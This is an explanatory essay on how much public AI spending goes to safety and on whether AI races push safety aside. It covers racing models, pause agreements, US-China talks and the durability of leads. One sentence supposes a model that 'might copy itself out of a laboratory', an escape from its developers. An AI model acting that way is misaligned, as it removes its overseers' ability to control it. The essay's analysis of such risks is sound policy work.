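The best-known attempt to measure safety's share of AI research is based on article counts, not funding. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown's CSET, estimated in 2024 that about 2 percent of the AI articles published from 2017 to 2022, or roughly 30,000, concerned safety.

Article counts are a reasonable way to compare how much attention researchers give different subjects, but a poor guide to spending. One article may take a mathematician a month, while another describes a model that cost many millions of dollars to train. AI companies also publish little about their most expensive work. The count includes research funded by companies and charities as well as governments, so it cannot show how public funders divide their money.

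In the journal *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Whether Britain's October package meets that target depends on what counts as safety. The share is 67 percent, about twice the target, if all four security lines count, but 19 percent if only AISI does. Neither figure is exactly what the researchers meant, because the package also includes investments and training, which are not research. A government that adopted such a target would have to publish its definition first, or departments would have an incentive to relabel existing work.

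### What budgets leave out

Even with more money, CAISI could be short of people, because the House bill caps the number of technical experts it may hire and companies compete for the same engineers. If each expert cost $250,000 a year with overheads, a hypothetical but modest figure, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

Access to models costs governments very little, but AISI and CAISI cannot test a model before release without its developer's consent. If a company refused, the institute would have the same budget but would know only what the public could see of that company's models. EconoTimes reports that the companies' support for the British biosecurity laboratory includes "trusted access" to relevant models. The laboratory may find this more useful than the credits, since scientists cannot buy access to a model its developer has withheld from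 the public.

Legal powers also cost the state little, because companies pay most of the cost of complying. When Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, the government saved almost nothing, and safety's share of American public AI spending would have been about the same before and after. The European Union's delay to its high-risk rules does not show up in its budget either. Spending figures alone therefore leave out two of the biggest recent changes in AI policy.

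Britain may move in the other direction. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced new measures on October 12. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that they include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. Ministers will also consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to deal with insecure technology at its source. If software makers become liable, they may spend far more on security than the cyber shield's £60 million cost, and none of that will count as public spending.

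Finally, some safety work is funded from budgets that aren't labelled as AI safety. In April, the UK government (2026) promised £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, separate from the October package. UK Research and Innovation's general budget includes significant AI funding on top of the £1.6 billion. In the United States, the National Security Agency tests frontier models in secret, and the White House has asked DARPA to study how to understand and control AI.

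Even when budgets are published, it can be hard to tell how much of the money goes to safety. The House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, which gives university researchers access to computing and data. Representative Jay Obernolte said researchers needed it to develop "safe and trustworthy AI", but they can use the same machines to make models more powerful. Counting safety spending accurately would require looking at the individual projects.

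Those projects may also change even if the budget doesn't. Kovac reports that a proposed rule would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which research proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that NSF would still award grants on merit. If the rule takes effect, safety research at NSF will depend more on whether the administration in office wants it.

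## Does racing push safety aside, and does dropping safety help a country win?

Government budgets for safety don't show whether rivalry makes developers ignore it. Many people fear that competitors in an AI race will skip precautions to save time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this risk in *Racing to the Precipice*, and later researchers have built on it.

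In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. A team could be a company or a country. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions cost speed, so

score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' safety levels make no difference, because they never finish.

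The model also includes a number called enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing to another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. A rival's victory is therefore as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1, and the team does not care who wins when it is 0.

### Two teams

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.1, both teams know both figures, and enmity is 1. If both take every precaution, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.1, so A wins and nothing goes wrong. But B can do better by cutting its safety to 0.45. This raises its score to 0.65, so it beats A and has a 45 percent chance that its AI works, which is much better for B than certain defeat.

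A can see this coming, so it cuts its own safety as well. It is secure only when B could not win even with no precautions at all. That takes a score of 1.1, which means a safety level of 0.4. A still wins, as it would have if both teams had been careful, but the chance of disaster has gone from zero to 60 percent. In general,

winner's safety = gap in capability / enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

A smaller gap therefore makes the race more dangerous. With a gap of 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 90 percent, while a gap of 1 or more would let A take every precaution. Less enmity also makes the race safer. At enmity 0.5, A can keep its safety at 0.8. B could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, but it would gain nothing, because A's 0.8 chance of success is already worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to B.

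### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams' capabilities vary at random and calculated the average chance of disaster. The percentages below come from their formulas, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
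| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind. Information about rivals also makes it more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows nothing about the others cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, but a team that sees a rival just ahead or just behind knows that a small cut could decide the race.

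Extra teams can, however, make the race slightly safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. With capabilities of up to 4 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five.

Racing leaves the teams worse off even by their own standards. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and calculates each team's expected payoff. With two teams, each wins half the time on average, however much they both cut safety. At enmity 1, a team's expected payoff is 0.5 if both take every precaution, but only 0.29 if they race with full information.

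In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance adds to a country's chance of winning. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Countries that know one another's capabilities run less risk than countries that know only their own, except in highly decisive races. Whether the United States and China should tell each other more about their AI may therefore depend on whether they think a small lead would decide the race.

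### When safety research raises the risk

Safety research may reduce danger, but it may also persuade a government to use a technology it would otherwise have left alone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better.

Safety research can raise the chance of disaster, as in this invented example. A country can choose between a cautious version of a military AI system, with a 5 percent chance of disaster, and a powerful version with a 40 percent chance. It uses the cautious version because it judges the powerful one too dangerous. Researchers then halve the powerful version's risk to 20 percent. The country decides that the advantage is now worth the risk and switches, so the research has raised the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 20. If the researchers had cut the risk to 3 percent,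 the switch would have made everyone safer. If the country had been using the powerful version all along, the cut to 20 percent would have halved its risk.

This result supports continuing to work on safety until it is good enough, and restricting deployment in the meantime. It only weakly supports doing less research, and it is still a theoretical result about how governments might behave.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race is not always the most dangerous. A country that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, holds back from the risky technology until it catches up. But a very hostile country that is slightly behind may gamble on a risky system because it sees no other way to win. In that case, the danger falls if it draws level. If they are right, keeping a very hostile rival just behind could be riskier than a long lead or a tie.

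### One winner, and a price for safety

Armstrong and colleagues assumed a single winner, which Arbel and Tokson doubt AI will produce. If several countries or companies end up with powerful systems, each has less reason to cut corners for the sake of first place. But the number of possible accidents also grows. If two developers each run a 10 percent risk of disaster, independently, the chance of at least one disaster is

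1 − 0.9² = 19 percent.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three companies. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning the main commercial prize, but an accident at any company destroys everyone's stake. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule designed to maximize their joint gains, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan attributes about two thirds of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, and the rest to each company bearing only part of the harm its speed could cause.

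Gan took two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75 percent, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The model shows how much a race could add to the danger if the danger is already large. When Gan starts from 25 percent, the contest explains less than half of the gap.

Safety also may not always come at the expense of speed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) represents the tradeoff between capability and safety with a number, θ, that can be large, small or negative. If θ is 0.5, making a system 10 percent more capable leaves it about 5 percent less safe for the same spending on safety. If θ is negative, the more capable system is also safer. The market can reward both qualities together. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that is fast but crashes, or one that is safe but cannot find its way. *Market Incentives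 for AI Safety Investment* (2026) adds that companies building products on a language model pay for its accidents, which gives both them and the model's developer a reason to invest in safety.

These incentives work best for failures that customers notice. A model that serves customers well but might copy itself out of a laboratory does not hurt its developer's business until it does so. Rendall and colleagues argue that developing very general AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. The assumption that safety slows development therefore seems more realistic for loss of control than for everyday reliability.

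### Can rivals agree?

Rival governments have sometimes agreed to restrain themselves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites American and Soviet limits on nuclear arms, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Paris climate agreement. Each relied on terms that the parties could check.

The United States and China held several talks on AI in the fall of 2026. At the White House on September 24, President Xi Jinping urged that AI remain under human control, while President Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The same day, Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the two governments had just held a dialogue on AI, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The White House said the leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to call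 the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes much the same disagreement as in September. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two men had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI…* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips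 and export controls remained.

The two rivals can agree on some things, but none of these steps slows either country down. A safety channel does not limit what anyone builds, and neither government can easily check whether a human took part in the other's military decisions. The channel could still be valuable if it stops one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends going further and exchanging the locations of major data centers and updates on the abilities of unreleased models. This would prepare the two countries to verify a later agreement and help each judge whether the other was close to something dangerous. But if officials on both sides believe that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world, learning that they are nearly tied could lead them to cut safety.

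A pause in AI development would be much harder to sustain than a safety channel. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both gain from pausing, because the danger and the cost of development fall, but each is tempted to continue in secret. Monitoring prevents this only if it gives the other side time to respond. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Under these assumptions, a country that cheats after two years has 16 times as much computing power and can do its own research four times as fast.

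A rival that would have needed 12 months to catch the paused leader at the start of the pause would by then need less than six. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to monitor each other more closely, until the monitoring costs more than they gain from the pause. In Gan's example, that happens after about 19 months. If both countries also did safety research that the other could verify, the pause could last about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to almost 32. The AI Futures Project has proposed a 60-month pause, from 2035 to 2040.

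Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that nobody stops the growth in computing power. An agreement that also limited new chips could last longer. Even when a pause is workable in the model, both countries might race because neither wants to be the only one to stop.

### How long does a lead last?

Supporters of lighter rules argue that winning will make up for any harm done on the way. According to Abiri, this argument holds only if a temporary lead becomes a lasting one, rules slow companies enough to matter, and being first brings more security than the lack of rules takes away.

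Abiri tests the first premise by comparing the best American and Chinese models, with figures from Stanford University's AI Index.

| Measure | Earlier American lead | Later American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
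| MATH, a set of competition problems | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

The gap closed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and US companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. One reason is that matching an existing model gets cheaper over time. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out, and about $450,000 two years later.

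Exam scores overstate how far the gap has closed because they have a maximum. Once the leader gets almost every answer right, a follower can match its score even if the leader is still improving in ways the exam doesn't measure. The lag in months is a better measure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

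That figure covers Chinese models, whether or not their developers publish them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives a rougher estimate for open models, which anyone can download and run. It puts the open-source community "perhaps several months behind the frontier". The best open models are Chinese, so the two estimates probably describe much the same gap. Together, they suggest that an American company can be first with a new ability but will have it to itself for less than a year.

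The best reply is that a lead of a few months could matter more in future than it has so far. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites research by METR, which tests AI systems, that found the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months up to early 2025. At that rate, a rival seven months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader can. If the doubling time fell to three and a half months, a rival with the same lag could complete tasks only a quarter as long.

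Some people expect such a gap to become permanent once AI systems do most AI research. Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic was raising money and so had good reason to make that prediction, but there is also a more general argument for it. If AI systems do the research, a country with more chips can run more of them, so the American advantage in chips could count for more than it did in Abiri's figures. Those figures end in early 2025 and are not enough to settle the question.

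### How much do rules slow companies?

OpenAI has warned that AI development will move to countries with little oversight, and other companies say that safety requirements divert money and time. Abiri responds with the example of China, where Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited about six months for the security assessment that the 2023 rules required. Once regulators had standardized the paperwork, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. Chinese companies narrowed the gap with their American rivals while facing stricter rules on releasing chatbots. But the rules exempted research inside companies, so they delayed products more than the development of new models.

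Abiri's examples from other industries are weaker. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress passed a series of reforms, starting in 1992. Britain's financial regulator let companies test products in a supervised trial known as a sandbox, which cut the average time to approval by 40 percent. These examples show that regulators can work faster, but neither compares regulation with no regulation, which is what the companies say they want. Firms that completed the sandbox also attracted 6.6 times as much investment as similar firms outside it, but they were probably stronger to begin with.

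Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can be costly. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

Abiri's first two arguments are also in tension, because the shorter a lead is, the more a delay matters. A six-month wait like ERNIE Bot's would use up almost all of a seven-month lead. The 30 days of early government access in Trump's June order would use up about a seventh, and the developer could keep working on its next model in the meantime. Tests before release therefore reduce a lead much less than limits on development do, and treating all rules alike in an argument about speed obscures this difference.

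### Does being first make a country safer?

The argument that strength brings security is old. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski held that a much stronger state does not need to fight for what it wants, and that a weaker one would be foolish to attack it. Vice President Vance applied similar reasoning to AI when he presented American leadership as the way to protect the country's own systems.

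Abiri replies that AI's dangers do not come only from rival states. If open models gain an ability some months after frontier models do, criminals and terrorists can use it too, whichever country was first. Requiring suppliers to screen DNA orders protects people even if the dangerous model came from abroad. Abiri is less convincing on disinformation. OpenAI could identify its own images more than 95 percent of the time after ordinary edits such as cropping, but a foreign intelligence service could use an image generator whose developer does not cooperate. Domestic labeling rules would do little about that.

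Rendall and colleagues are more worried about war. Inspectors can count missiles, but nobody has a reliable way to compare two countries' AI, so each side might think it would win. A country that saw its rival's AI improving very quickly might attack the rival's data centers before it was too late. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a likely place for a conflict between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues admit that a government might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely.

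Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be losing to a rival. That is Armstrong's case of maximum enmity, in which each side considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The security argument for dropping safety rules is therefore strongest when the rules only slow a country's own military systems. It is weakest when they guard against dangers that spread or that nobody controls, because security against a rival does not help much when the harm comes from elsewhere.

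### Must the cautious country lead first?

Some people who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously see it as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. He suggested that once the United States was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of superintelligence's benefits and a promise of noninterference if China accepted limits on the technology's spread. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies should build a lasting advantage and use it to shape what follows.

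The models support part of this. In Armstrong's model, a winner with a big enough lead can take every precaution. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. Gan also took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project. In practice, the United States gave up a little of its lead for security in June 2026, when the Commerce Department kept Anthropic's two most advanced AI models off the market for 19 days.

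But a lead makes caution possible, not certain. The United States was ahead in January 2025, when Trump revoked the rule that made developers report their safety tests. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and that the present one has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that sole control of superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

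The plan also depends on China accepting terms from a rival that is about to dominate it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. One of these works concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American nuclear dominance, and that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

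That treaty gives Aschenbrenner some support, because the countries that already had the bomb persuaded most others not to build one. It suggests that leaders can set terms for countries far behind them. But for a rival seven months behind, the Baruch Plan seems the closer comparison.

### Did the race begin as a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh regards the story that China is racing to superintelligence as largely a fiction, promoted by "US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues say much of the lobbying has come from the technology industry, which has private information about AI and a commercial interest in how governments respond. They note that groups with similar advantages have exaggerated foreign threats in the past. Western accounts of Japan's Fifth Generation project similarly misjudged a rival's aims.

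Rendall and colleagues find little sign in AI of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which seems inconsistent with a desperate race. Yet in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended pursuing artificial general intelligence through a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

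The main objection is that Chinese leaders use the language of rivalry too. Abiri quotes Xi telling the Communist Party's leadership in 2018 to seize the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the party's newspaper that AI was a strategic height for which major powers were competing. But these statements are about chips, software and national strength. Neither describes superintelligence as a finish line, so they don't contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim.

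A secret race remains possible, though. Abiri accepts that Beijing's internal debates are hidden and that scholars have to infer its intentions from speeches and rule changes.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if it believes that the United States is doing so. False claims that a rival is racing can therefore increase the danger, because the rival hears them too and could start racing in response.

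### Evidence about firms and evidence about states

Much of the evidence that racing harms safety comes from companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between the United States and China, and cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as evidence that the racers are minimizing their spending on safety. But those laboratories are private companies that were also competing with one another for customers and investors, so their decisions are weak evidence of what a government would do.

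Companies would keep racing even if China fell far behind. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan's model of competing companies suggests that the audits could reduce the danger but would not slow the race, since each company would still gain as much from going faster. A rule that bound all the companies would achieve far more than restraint by one of them.

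A government can impose such a rule on domestic companies, but nobody can impose one on both the United States and China. This is the strongest argument against strict domestic limits. In Gan's model of two countries, some rules that reduce the leader's own risk raise the risk for the world if the follower keeps racing. These rules slow the leader late in development, when its systems are already very capable, which gives the follower a chance to catch up at the most dangerous stage. Rules that spread the delay over the whole of development avoid much of this problem.

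There is less evidence about states. The clearest recent case is Trump's decision in May 2026 to postpone his order on testing AI models. In an older example, the Soviet Union accepted a shared danger for the sake of deterrence with its "dead hand" system, a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Abiri reads China's decision to soften its 2023 rules on generative AI as an attempt to keep its developers competitive. But Chinese companies had objected to the draft, so the change may have had more to do with domestic business concerns.

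In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the next five years. The specialists rated "competitive dynamics", meaning races that increase the chance of unsafe releases, among the five most severe. They put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm at 16.6 percent if governments and companies carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm included both more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses, so some of the catastrophes they had in mind may have been financial.

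The specialists put the chance below 10 percent with practical safeguards in place, which suggests they thought the problem was treatable. These figures are forecasts, and because the definition covered races between companies as well as between states, they do not show which kind of race worried the specialists more.
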